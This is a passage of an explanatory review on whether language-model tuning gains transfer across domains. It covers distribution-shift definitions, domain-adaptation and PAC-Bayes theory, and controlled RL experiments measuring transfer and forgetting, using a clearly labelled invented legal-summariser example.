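# Do language-model gains on curated domains transfer? Out-of-distribution generalisation of text-generation pipelines

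## What "out of distribution" means for a text-generation pipeline

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of general text (pretraining), then adapt it to particular work, often with examples from a single field such as law or mathematics. They frequently present the adapted system as better in general. Researchers who study out-of-distribution generalisation test whether the gains from adaptation also appear on inputs unlike those examples.

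Court judgments are long and take lawyers hours to read, so there is obvious demand for a model that summarises them. *A Data Science Approach to Calcutta High Court Judgments* (2025), for instance, collected one Indian court's judgments from a public website and trained an existing summarisation model, Pegasus, on head notes, the short summaries that accompany reported cases. Suppose a company does something similar with a few thousand judgments on contract disputes, measures a sizeable improvement on further contract judgments, and advertises "a better summariser". The measurement only shows that the model is better at summarising contract judgments. A hospital could not tell from it whether the model would be any better at summarising discharge letters.

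The company is selling a pipeline, meaning everything that turns an input into text: the model, its training, the prompt (the written instructions that accompany each input), and any steps that look up documents or check the output. The base model is the model before the company applied its method. Many researchers use that term only for a model that has just been pretrained, but the company's starting model may already have had a lot of other tuning.

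### Four ways to tune a pipeline

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs examples of good answers, here judgments paired with summaries by lawyers. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that each successive token (a word or fragment) of the lawyer's summary becomes more probable. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a per-token update that takes effect when the preceding text is close to examples the model has seen. Whether the gains transfer to a new domain therefore depends on how close that text must be.

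In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying supplied answers. An automatic check rewards correct attempts, such as a number that matches the known answer or a program that passes its tests. *WildTrace* (2026) outlines one widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model produces a group of answers to each question and training favours those that earned more reward than the rest of their group. This approach is poorly suited to summaries, because a program can check that a summary gives the right date and winner but not that the summary is good.

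Preference tuning gets round that by having people, or another model, choose the better of two answers. In the older method, developers train a second model to predict those choices, then use RL to train the first model to produce answers with high predicted scores. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that direct preference optimisation drops the second model and trains directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both methods use judgements of whole responses and include examples of what to avoid. According to Lambert, preference tuning mostly changes style, with a smaller effect on capability.

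Prompt optimisation leaves the weights alone and changes only the instructions. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a search, with a space of possible prompts and a way of estimating how well each one performs. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a plain version that uses three separate sets of examples:

1. Run the current prompt on the training set and collect the examples it gets wrong.
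2. Show the prompt and those failures to a language model, which proposes revised prompts.
3. Score the revisions on the validation set and keep the best.
4. After at most three rounds, score the winner on the test set, which has played no part in the search.

More elaborate optimisers such as *GEPA* (2025) have the model reflect in writing on its trials and draw general rules from them. Some of those rules, such as "state the outcome first", will carry over to other material, but others, such as "always give the limitation period", will not. A search run only on contract judgments provides no way to distinguish them.

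### Distributions, domains and kinds of shift

A distribution gives the probability of each possible pair of input X and correct answer Y. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses P_tr(X, Y) for the training distribution and P_te(X, Y) for the test distribution. A test is in distribution if the two are equal and out of distribution (OOD) if they differ.

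Training and test data can differ in two ways, because the probability of an input-answer pair is a product, p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x). *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) uses the term covariate shift when only p(x) changes, so the inputs differ but the right answer to any given input stays the same. In label shift, the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. The paper's example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software and praise for mascara. When both change, the paper calls it a full shift. A summariser that moves from court judgments to hospital discharge letters probably faces a full shift, since a lawyer wants the ruling and a doctor wants the medication list.

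In text generation, a distribution covers more than inputs and answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, also includes the user's goals, the form of the interaction and even the scoring rule. On that view, changing the evaluator is also a distribution shift, even if the judgments stay the same.

"Domain" is a looser term with no precise definition, as Hupkes and colleagues concede. They use it for collections of texts with different topics or styles. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (Plank, 2016) proposes treating a domain as a region in a space with many dimensions, such as language, topic, genre and the writer's age, where some texts are more typical members than others. For testing a method, it is usually enough to distinguish the source domain, which is the kind of data the developers trained or tuned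 on, from a target domain, which is a different kind on which someone then tests the result.

Contract judgments can give way to other material in several ways, and a pipeline that copes with one change may fail at another.

| What changes | Example for the contract-judgment summariser |
|---|---|
| New items of the same kind | Contract judgments from the same collection that played no part in tuning |
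| New topic | Criminal appeals |
| New style or format | A transcript of the hearing instead of the written judgment |
| Harder instances | A 300-page contract judgment with two dissents |
| New task | Answering a client's question about the judgment |
| New language | Contract judgments in French |
| New model | The optimised prompt, moved to a different language model |

The first row involves no shift. It is the ordinary test of whether the method learned anything beyond its own examples, and a random split of the data provides it. Testing on new topics requires a topic-disjoint split, which keeps each topic within a single set, because a random split scatters each topic across all the sets. In the last row, the inputs may stay the same. This row matters mostly for prompts, since people can copy them from one model to another.

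### A matter of degree, and often of guesswork

"Out of distribution" covers a range of distances from the training data, and a single test samples only one of them. For a model trained on contract disputes, a tenancy dispute is a small shift, a murder trial is a larger one, and a sonnet is larger still. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, Li and Hong (2023) criticise most benchmarks for holding the distance largely fixed, and they recommend evaluating models across a wider range of shifts.

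Pretraining makes the shift harder to define, because a discharge letter may be unlike the tuning data but familiar from pretraining. Yu and colleagues call defining the shift in that situation a fundamental open problem. One solution is to build a model whose whole training history is known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses TinyStories, a collection of stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no spelling mistakes, and adds typos at a controlled rate. A model trained from scratch on the clean stories has had essentially no exposure to typos, so the shift is certain, although the setting is far from that of any product.

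Outsiders mostly cannot check whether a commercial model's training data overlap with its test data. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored thirteen companies and judged that none adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports. The training data could therefore contain test questions or their answers, a problem known as contamination. Downloadable models are little better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable releases and found none that came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. California and the European Union now require developers to publish information about their training data, but only in summary, as Orr (2026) points out in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. The result is what Hupkes and colleagues call "assumed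 shift", where studies assume that training and test data differ without verifying it.

So nobody outside the developer can settle whether a given input is new to such a model. Checking whether the input differs from the data used for a particular method is much easier, because whoever applied the method chose those data. The base and tuned models also share the same pretraining, so comparing them on the same test shows what the method added. That may not be new knowledge, since tuning may only make it easier to draw out what the model had already learned.

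### Gains, gaps and forgetting

Write before(D) for the average score of the original system on domain D, and after(D) for the score once the method has done its work. Then:

- in-domain gain = after(source) − before(source), on new items
- transfer gain = after(target) − before(target)
- generalisation gap = after(source) − after(target)
- forgetting = a transfer gain below zero

The gap involves only one system, so it can also be calculated for the original one, as before(source) − before(target). Here are some invented scores out of 100 for the legal summariser.

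| Test material | Before | After | Change | Gap after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract judgments (source) | 60 | 80 | +20 | – |
| Discharge letters (target) | 40 | 58 | +18 | 22 |
| News articles (target) | 82 | 79 | −3 | 1 |

The method improved the discharge letters by 18 points, nearly as much as the judgments, so the 22-point gap on letters doesn't mean it failed to generalise. On news the gap has almost vanished, but the method made the results worse. The size of the gap can mislead because it also depends on the gap before tuning. The gap after tuning equals the gap before tuning, plus the in-domain gain, minus the transfer gain. For the letters that is 20 + 20 − 18 = 22, and the first 20 points were there before the company started.

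The 22-point gap may exist because discharge letters are harder to summarise. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark built around real-world shifts, recommends checking this by training a second system on the target domain and testing both systems there. If a summariser tuned on discharge letters scores 62 and the original scores 58, the shift accounts for 4 of the 22 points and the difficulty of the letters for the other 18. This check needs plenty of target-domain data, and a shortage of such data is often why people hope a method will transfer.

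The gap is nonetheless a standard measure, and the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists it as one. Yu and colleagues warn that a narrower gap can be misleading, because lowering the source score also narrows it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the transfer gain "relative robustness", but they also measure whether a system does better on the target than its higher source score would predict. The second measure distinguishes methods that handle shift from those that improve the system overall, though either kind would satisfy a customer who needs the system to work on discharge letters.

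Averages can also hide losses. Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly before tuning and 72 after. The transfer gain is 2 points, but the system may now get 10 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 12 right that it used to get wrong. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts changes item by item, and calls every change from a right answer to a wrong one "forgetting", whatever happens to the average.

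They also subtract the losses expected from lucky guesses. With four options, a model that guesses evenly gets one question right for every three it gets wrong, so a model with 30 wrong answers before tuning probably guessed about 10 others correctly. If 28% of those are wrong after tuning, guessing explains about 3 of the 10 losses.

### What the scores count

All these formulas work with any score, but different scores measure different things. For problems with checkable answers, the usual score is Pass@1, the share of problems a system solves in one attempt. Pass@N is the share it solves at least once in N attempts.

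Summaries and essays have no answer key, so researchers often report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the system's text to a reference text. The judge is often another language model, which is cheap and fast but has its own biases. If it favours long answers, a method that only lengthens summaries will raise the win rate in every domain, which will look the same as transfer.

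### Three questions that people confuse

To establish that a gain is real, evaluators need new items from the source domain, enough of them to rule out luck, and some assurance that the test questions did not leak into training. Only a before-and-after comparison on a target domain can show whether the gain transfers there, since the base model may have scored just as well as the tuned one. Checking whether the method weakens other abilities requires testing tasks that nobody was trying to improve, and developers have little commercial reason to do that.

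People often mistake evidence on one of these questions for evidence on another. In its advertisement, the company presents an answer to the first question as an answer to the second and omits the third. Based on the invented figures, it could truthfully claim a better summariser of contract judgments and discharge letters, but a newspaper that bought it would be worse off.

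## What theory can and cannot guarantee

Classical learning theory does not guarantee that a contract summariser that does well on contract judgments will also do well on discharge letters, so the company still has to test it on them. The theory compares a model's performance on a training sample with its performance on new data from the same distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that a change of distribution adds a separate term to the error. That term can be small only if the two distributions are related in some way. Theorists have worked out what kind of relation is enough, and their results are mostly discouraging.

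### A ceiling on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result, which applies to yes-or-no classification. A summary is not a yes-or-no answer, so suppose the company also sells a classifier that decides, for each sentence of a document, whether it belongs in the summary. Let H be the set of classifiers that the training method could produce. Then for every classifier h in H:

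target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

Each error is the share of sentences that h gets wrong in that domain. The other two terms depend on the two domains and on H, so they stay the same whichever classifier the company picks.

The divergence d measures how far the two domains differ in ways that matter to these classifiers. For any two classifiers in H, we can compare how often they disagree on source sentences with how often they disagree on target sentences. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two rates across all pairs, so it lies between 0 and 2. Domains that look quite different can still have a low divergence if the differences don't affect how often the classifiers disagree.

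λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is large when no single classifier does well in both domains, for instance because lawyers want to keep sentences about dates and doctors want to drop them.

The proof is short. Call the best joint classifier h*.

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target.
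2. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source.
3. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, plus ½d, plus the two errors of h*, which together make λ.

Here are some invented figures for the sentence classifier, before and after further tuning on contract judgments.

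| | Source error | ½d | λ | Ceiling on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 10% | 8% | 7% | 25% | 12% |
| After tuning | 4% | 8% | 7% | 19% | 18% |

Tuning lowered the source error by 6 points, which lowered the theorem's ceiling on target error by the same amount. The actual target error rose by 6 points, from 12% to 18%, which the theorem allows because 18% is still under the ceiling. Even a source error of zero would leave the ceiling at 15%, above the original 12%, so with these figures no result on contract judgments could prove that tuning had helped on the target.

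The company would also struggle to calculate its ceiling. It can estimate the divergence, d, without labels by training another classifier to tell source text from target text. The more mistakes that classifier makes, the closer the domains are. But almost any classifier could tell a court judgment from a discharge letter, which would push d towards 2 and the ceiling past 100%, too high to be informative.

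Ben-David and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they trained classifiers to recognise favourable reviews of one kind of product and tested them on reviews of clothing. When the training reviews were of books or DVDs, the distance between domains alone pushed the bound on the error rate well above one half, the error rate of tossing a coin. The calculated curves still had roughly the right shape, and more distant sources produced higher errors. The bound may therefore help in choosing between source domains, even where it can't guarantee a usable error rate.

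Estimating λ is harder still, because it requires labels from the target domain. The researchers treated λ as negligible for the reviews, since a classifier that counts favourable and unfavourable words should work for any product. They conceded that anyone with enough labelled target data to measure λ accurately would not need to adapt a classifier from another domain.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

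*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no training method can avoid these terms if it has only labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples to learn from. The paper considers three assumptions: a small divergence, a small λ, and covariate shift, where the right answer to any given input stays the same. A small divergence and a small λ are together enough for learning to succeed, but covariate shift plus only one of them is not.

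Their simplest example puts the data at evenly spaced points on a line. Each classifier is a cut-off that assigns 1 to points on its left and 0 to points on its right. The source examples are at odd-numbered points and all have the label 0, while the target examples are at even-numbered points and all have the label 1. Because the two sets interleave, no cut-off can separate them and the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, since no point belongs to both domains and so no point has two different labels. Yet a classifier that fits the source data mislabels almost every target example.

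The general proof uses two worlds. The correct label at every even-numbered point is 1 in one world and 0 in the other. A learner receives the same data in both, because the target examples are unlabelled. Any classifier it produces will be wrong in one world on each target point it gets right in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%. Its error rate is therefore at least 50% in at least one world, which is no better than chance. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because only target labels, or an assumption that replaces them, can distinguish the two worlds.

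Text resembles this example. Hardly any sentence from a discharge letter appears word for word in a contract judgment, so the data almost never contain the same input with a label from each domain. The data are therefore unlikely to contradict an assumption of covariate shift, but people gain very little by making it.

The same paper examines the popular remedy of giving extra weight to the source examples that most resemble the target. It describes two tasks that look identical to the learner. Reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to almost zero in one task, but raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other.

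The researchers deliberately constructed these worst cases, and they note that adaptation across domains clearly works in practice. Their theorems don't make transfer unlikely, but they mean the company can't establish that transfer will happen from contract judgments and unlabelled discharge letters alone, whatever method it uses.

### Equal scores, different models

The ceiling is the same for every model with the same source error, so it can't distinguish a model just under it from one far below. This matters because models with equal source scores often behave differently elsewhere. The classic demonstration is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), who call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data from the training domain.

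The team, mostly at Google, repeatedly trained production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Between runs they changed only arbitrary details, such as the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training like the starting weights. They then stress-tested the models on data from changed conditions, particular subgroups or deliberately edited inputs. In every application, models that scored about the same on ordinary held-out data gave noticeably different results on the stress tests.

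In an underspecified pipeline, the training data contain too little information to determine which of several patterns the model should use, so the outcome depends on chance details of training. Misleading training data are a different problem. One classifier of skin lesions, for example, relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The ink would help any model trained on those photographs to predict the diagnosis, so retraining should reproduce the fault.

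In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) forced several image models to fit the same data in different ways, and found useful features that ordinary training ignores. They concluded that in-domain scores can't be used to choose a model for out-of-distribution work without further assumptions.

A transfer gain that the company measures from a single training run may therefore be partly luck. The first section's invented summariser gained 18 points on discharge letters, but another run with a different seed could score the same 80 on contract judgments and gain only 5 points on discharge letters. Optimised prompts that tie on contract judgments may also differ on discharge letters. Neither paper tested today's large pretrained models, which may vary less between runs. Researchers can measure this variation by repeating the training and testing each result on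 the target domain.

### Recent guarantees for prompts, judges and trained models

For years, theoretical bounds for large neural networks were vacuous, meaning that they guaranteed something like "the error rate is below 150%". Several recent papers do better with PAC-Bayes theory, which rewards solutions that were probable in advance. Before looking at the data, the researcher gives every possible solution a prior probability. For a single chosen solution with prior probability P, a typical bound is:

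true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(m/δ)) / 2m]

Here m is the number of examples and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. A solution with a low prior probability P has a large ln(1/P), so it needs more examples for the same guarantee.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) applied this idea to prompt optimisation in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*. Their prior is the probability a language model assigns to the prompt's wording, so short, natural prompts get tighter bounds. They built on work by Akinwande and colleagues (2023), whose bounds were tight only where data were plentiful, and improved the prior by first giving the language model a description of the task.

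Their experiment used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model to detect hate speech in online comments. With at most 160 examples per prompt, the best bound guaranteed an error rate below 46.8%, at 90% confidence, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?". That prompt's test error was 11.2%. A much longer prompt, tuned only for accuracy, had a similar test error of 14.1%, but its bound was 163%, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The theory therefore gives some reason to prefer plain prompts, but its bounds are far above the error rates measured on an ordinary test set.

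Guarantees can be much tighter for models that judge other models' outputs. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, studied judges that label responses as safe or unsafe. The prior probability depends on how many bits it takes to store the changes made by fine-tuning, so they compressed those changes drastically. On their largest dataset, with about 300,000 examples, this guaranteed an error rate below a limit of 17% to 23%, depending on the judge. A standard version of the same fine-tuning gave no useful guarantee. Compression lowered accuracy on that dataset by 2 to 7 points.

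Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did something similar for RL on a model with 4 billion parameters. They trained a full-sized teacher, then trained a student version with very few adjustable parameters to imitate it. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the accuracy they could guarantee was 9–51% above the base model's. This proves an in-domain gain, which earlier theory could not do for models of this size.

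All three papers assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Madras and colleagues' theorem treats the examples as independent draws from one distribution. Lamb and colleagues also require the judged model, its settings, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) and the mix of user prompts to stay fixed. If the company certifies a model judge on the base model's summaries and then uses it to measure gains from tuning, the certificate doesn't cover the tuned model's summaries, because tuning has changed the judged model.

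The out-of-distribution version of Zhu and colleagues' bound needs labelled examples from the target domain. If those examples played no part in choosing the model, the penalty for complexity disappears and only sampling error remains. The guarantee then amounts to testing on the target domain and reporting the margin of error. With 1,000 labelled target items, the standard formula gives a margin of about 4 points at 95% confidence. A transfer gain compares two systems on each item, so each result can range from −1 to 1 and the margin doubles to almost 8 points.

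### Which strategies survive training

Theoretical work on what training does to a model might explain why gains transfer in some cases and not in others. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) derives an explicit formula for out-of-distribution error and measures the damage from forgetting, but only for a transformer (the standard language-model design) with a single layer, while current models have dozens.

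Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, simplify in a different way. They treat the model as choosing a strategy from a fixed list, such as "search every case" or "simplify the algebra", and then carrying it out. Training on one set of problems changes which strategies the model chooses on others. Their account of RL has four steps:

1. Represent each problem by a list of numbers, its features. The overlap between the target problem and a training problem measures how strongly a change learned on the training problem carries over to the target.
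2. For each strategy, add up the overlaps of all the training problems that it solves. The total is that strategy's support.
3. Training keeps the strategy or strategies with the most support and drives the rest to zero probability.
4. The survivors keep their original proportions. If the base model chose one of them twice as often as another, the trained model does too.

If the model always carries out a valid strategy correctly, its success rate on the target after RL is:

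success after RL = (base probability of kept strategies that work) / (base probability of all kept strategies)

Suppose the base model chooses between strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that there are two training problems, each with an overlap of 1 with the target. A and B solve both problems, so each has a support of 2. C solves only one, so its support is 1. RL discards C and keeps A and B, whose probabilities become 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

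For SFT, Cheng and colleagues' model counts support only from strategies that appear in the example answers. If those answers use B for both training problems, SFT puts all the probability on B, even though A would have worked just as well.

| Strategies that work on the target | Success before training | After RL | After SFT on answers that use B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0 |
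| B and C | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Only C | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Success on the two training problems rises to 100% in every row, so the source score cannot be used to predict performance on the target. Neither can the base model's target score, which is 0.50 both where RL improves the result and where RL makes it worse. To make that prediction, one would need to know which strategies the target requires.

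SFT is riskier than RL in this example because it does better when the demonstrated strategy suits the target but fails completely when it doesn't. If the demonstrations use several strategies equally, SFT can keep more than one, but it doesn't generally preserve the base model's proportions. The researchers conclude that SFT is more prone to severe forgetting and that the result depends heavily on whose answers it copies.

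The same reasoning explains how RL can lower or raise Pass@N without teaching the model anything new. When only C works, the base model succeeds at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time, and the RL model never does. But suppose the only working strategy has a base probability of 0.001, and RL keeps it in a set of strategies whose base probabilities total 0.05. Its probability rises to 0.02, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rises from about 10% to 87%. A higher Pass@N therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned a new strategy.

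### What the strategy model leaves out

These results are exact only under strong assumptions. The training problems must have orthogonal features, so that learning one doesn't affect another. Cheng and colleagues say that a weaker condition, linear independence, is enough. Even that requires at least as many feature dimensions as training problems, and real training sets contain tens of thousands of problems, many of them near-copies.

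The theory also assumes that the features are fixed. In a real model, training can change how the model represents a problem, and hence which other problems it treats as similar. If a model came to represent contract disputes and treatment decisions as the same kind of argument, its overlaps would change, and this theory cannot describe that change.

In the theory, the list of strategies is also fixed, and the base model gives each of them some probability from the start, so RL can't invent a new one. In the researchers' own experiments, 12.7% of responses after RL used an approach that was missing from 16 base-model attempts at the same question. That doesn't settle whether RL invented those approaches, because an approach the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 attempts about 44% of the time.

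Finally, the theorem's clean split between kept and discarded strategies applies to a fully trained model, in the limit as the weight of the KL penalty approaches zero. This penalty keeps the model's probabilities close to those of the base model. With a weight of 1, C would keep a probability of about 0.08 in the example above instead of falling to 0. With no penalty, the trained model would use only the valid strategies that were already most probable under the base model. Stopping training early or using a substantial penalty should make both the gains and the losses smaller.

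The theory also assumes that training does not change how well the model carries out valid strategies. After training, a model might choose the right approach to a discharge letter more often but make more mistakes with the drug names.

For now, the theory explains results better than it predicts them. Forecasting a transfer gain would require listing a real model's strategies, measuring the overlaps, and knowing which strategies work on the target. Cheng and colleagues describe their mixed benchmark results as compatible with the theory, but almost any mixture of gains and losses would be compatible with it until someone measures those quantities independently.

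## Reinforcement learning on one domain: controlled experiments

In a controlled experiment, researchers train a copy of a base model on one domain, then give the original and the copy the same tests in many domains, so only the added training can explain a difference in results. Comparing two commercial models is a poor way to find out whether RL on mathematics improves legal reasoning, because their developers probably used different base models, data and settings, any of which could explain a difference.

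The design is stronger if researchers train several copies of a model on different domains with the same settings. Some changes, such as longer answers, may result from RL on any domain and should appear in every copy. If only the copy trained on code gets worse at medicine, the code data are the likely cause.

### Three copies of a small model

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, ran this kind of experiment alongside a comparison of released models. They trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40,000 problems each. One copy trained on mathematics, one on programming and one on questions from knowledge-intensive subjects. Training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), described in the first section, and made one pass through the problems. The team then tested the copies on 16 benchmarks: four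 in mathematics, seven in programming, and five covering medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables.

None of the copies gained significantly outside its own domain. The maths copy gained 3.13 points on maths and lost 1.81 points elsewhere, both statistically significant changes. The code copy also got significantly better in its own domain and significantly worse outside it. The knowledge copy improved at maths, but it did not improve significantly across maths and code combined. It got significantly worse on the knowledge benchmarks, even though its reward during training rose by 71%. Its training questions came from a different collection than the benchmarks, so the two may differ considerably despite sharing the label "knowledge-intensive".

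The team repeated the maths run with a newer algorithm, DAPO, and got a similar result, with a gain of 3.96 points in maths and a loss of 1.27 elsewhere. When they switched the base model to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the trained model gained 6.47 points in maths and 1.41 elsewhere, both significant.

Hu and colleagues emphasise the difference between the two gains, which was about 5 points in all three maths runs. They conclude that the weak generalisation comes from RL, not the base model. But anyone who wants to use the model outside maths needs to know the transfer gain, which was negative for one base model and positive for the other.

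Longer training widened the difference. After 100 steps the maths copy had gained 1.74 points in maths and lost 0.31 elsewhere, and after 1,200 steps it had gained 4.72 and lost 1.47.

These effects are small, and the measurements are less certain than their decimal places imply. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the original model scored 84.2% and the main maths copy 87.1%. A checkpoint from the longer run, after the same single pass through the data, scored 72.6%. All the later variants built on the same original scored between 66% and 73%, so the evaluation may have changed between experiments. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the significance tests account for random variation only in the choice of questions, not in training.

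### Does the structure of the reasoning explain it?

Hu and colleagues explain their results by proposing that gains transfer between domains that call for similar reasoning. They describe maths and code as "structured", with definite logical steps and formal notation, and law, medicine and finance as "unstructured", relying more on context and judgement.

To support the division, they had one language model solve 1,470 benchmark tasks and another label each step of its reasoning as planning, setting up, executing, checking and so on. They then measured how much the mix of steps differed between domains, on a scale where zero means identical. The difference was 0.18 between maths and code, 0.29 between maths and knowledge, and 0.69 between code and knowledge.

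This supports grouping maths with code, but it doesn't explain the transfer results very well. The measure is symmetric, so it can't explain why training on knowledge helped with maths while training on maths hurt performance on knowledge. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning includes structured reasoning. If so, training on knowledge should also have improved performance on knowledge questions, but it made performance worse.

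The separate knowledge benchmarks raise a bigger problem. These are the changes from the original model, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Maths copy | Code copy | Knowledge copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (medical research) | +2.0 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | −2.8 | −3.9 | −4.0 |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | +1.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| LegalBench (law) | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| FinBench (finance) | −7.3 | −4.8 | −10.6 |

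The three columns look similar. All the copies got worse at finance, did slightly better on one medical benchmark and worse on the other, and hardly changed on law. The training domain seems to have mattered less than something the runs shared, perhaps a change in how the model lays out its answers.

Structured domains did not always help each other either. The copy trained on code lost 4.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its results were uneven even within programming, where it gained 14.1 points on one benchmark, BigCodeBench, and lost 12.2 on another, HumanEval.

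The Llama run fits the theory worst. Maths training raised its MedQA score from 20.1% to 53.5% and lowered its score on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, from 56.1% to 39.5%. The original model probably often gave the right MedQA answer in a form that the marking program could not read, since maths problems are unlikely to have taught it that much medicine.

### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

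A marking program may look for answers only between a pair of tags or inside a box, and give a correct answer anywhere else a score of zero. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems and tags every answer. After training it solves 66 but leaves the tags off 12 of the correct answers, so its score drops to 54. The 6-point drop looks like forgetting, although the model now solves 6 more problems. Training can also produce a false gain if it only teaches the model to use the tags.

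In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths, code and logic puzzles. They used two versions of the model, one straight from pretraining and one that its developers had also tuned to follow instructions. They trained each version on three choices of maths data, and in all six runs the average puzzle score rose and the average code score fell. Training the pretrained version on DeepScaleR, a collection of maths problems, raised its puzzle average from 9.1% to 24.1% and lowered its code average from 67.5% to 60.6%.

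Li and colleagues attribute the puzzle gains to logical skills that maths and puzzles share, but some of the gains probably came from the model learning to give its answers in the required format. Before training, the pretrained version scored 0.27% on ZebraLogicBench, a set of puzzles about arrangements such as who lives in which house. Maths training raised that to around 20%, but code training raised it to 31%, about what the instruction-tuned version scored before this training. In the instruction-tuned version, maths training lowered the ZebraLogicBench score in every run, and the puzzle gains came entirely from Knights and Knaves, puzzles about who is lying.

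The results on code were just as uneven. After the DeepScaleR training, the pretrained version gained 12 points on HumanEval and lost 26 on MBPP, though both benchmarks involve writing short Python functions.

After code training, the pretrained version fell from 56.4% to 50.8% on MATH-500 and from 17.9% to 13.9% on Knights and Knaves. The instruction-tuned version rose from 69.0% to 72.0% on MATH-500 and from 10.1% to 17.6% on Knights and Knaves. Li and colleagues examined the pretrained version's outputs and found that its answers to other tasks had become inconsistent in format, which prevented the marking program from extracting correct ones. They suspect that the rigid structure of the code data caused the inconsistency.

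Their clearest evidence comes from testing the same trained weights with different templates, the fixed wording that surrounds each question. After training on Knights and Knaves, the pretrained version scored 3.0%, 51.8% or 64.4% on MBPP, depending on the template, compared with 64.8% before training. How much the model appears to have forgotten on MBPP therefore depends on the template. On HumanEval, however, its score fell from 70.1% to between 60% and 64% with all three templates, which looks more like a real loss of ability.

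The instruction-tuned version was even more sensitive to the prompt template. It scored 73.2% on MATH-500 with the template used in training and 1.8% with the usual template for Qwen models.

A template can also change how a model reasons, so not all of these swings are extraction failures. Researchers can separate the two causes by counting unreadable answers before and after training and by reading a sample of the wrong ones. A customer's software may also be unable to use an unreadable answer. A better prompt or a more tolerant program might easily fix that, but neither would restore a lost skill.

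How the reward is given can matter as much as the data. Li and colleagues trained the pretrained version on logic-grid puzzles with partial credit for each correct cell, and its MATH-500 score rose from 56.4% to 69.0%. When they gave credit only for a completely correct grid, the model hardly ever earned a reward, training collapsed, and the score fell to 41.8%.

Training on all three domains together gave the best overall average, 56.6%, up from 31.5% before training. That is useful for building a model, but it isn't evidence of transfer, because every test domain was also in the training data.

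### Larger models and more training

Perhaps these models were too small to learn anything general. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems, and repeated each configuration three times. On 500 new problems of the same kind, the error rate fell so regularly that a simple formula describes it:

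error rate = constant × compute^(−k)

The exponent k increases with model size but levels off. With the values fitted to the pretrained versions, doubling the compute cuts the error rate by about 8% of its current value for a 72-billion-parameter model and about 3% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Curves fitted only to models of up to 32 billion parameters correctly predicted how efficiently the largest model would learn.

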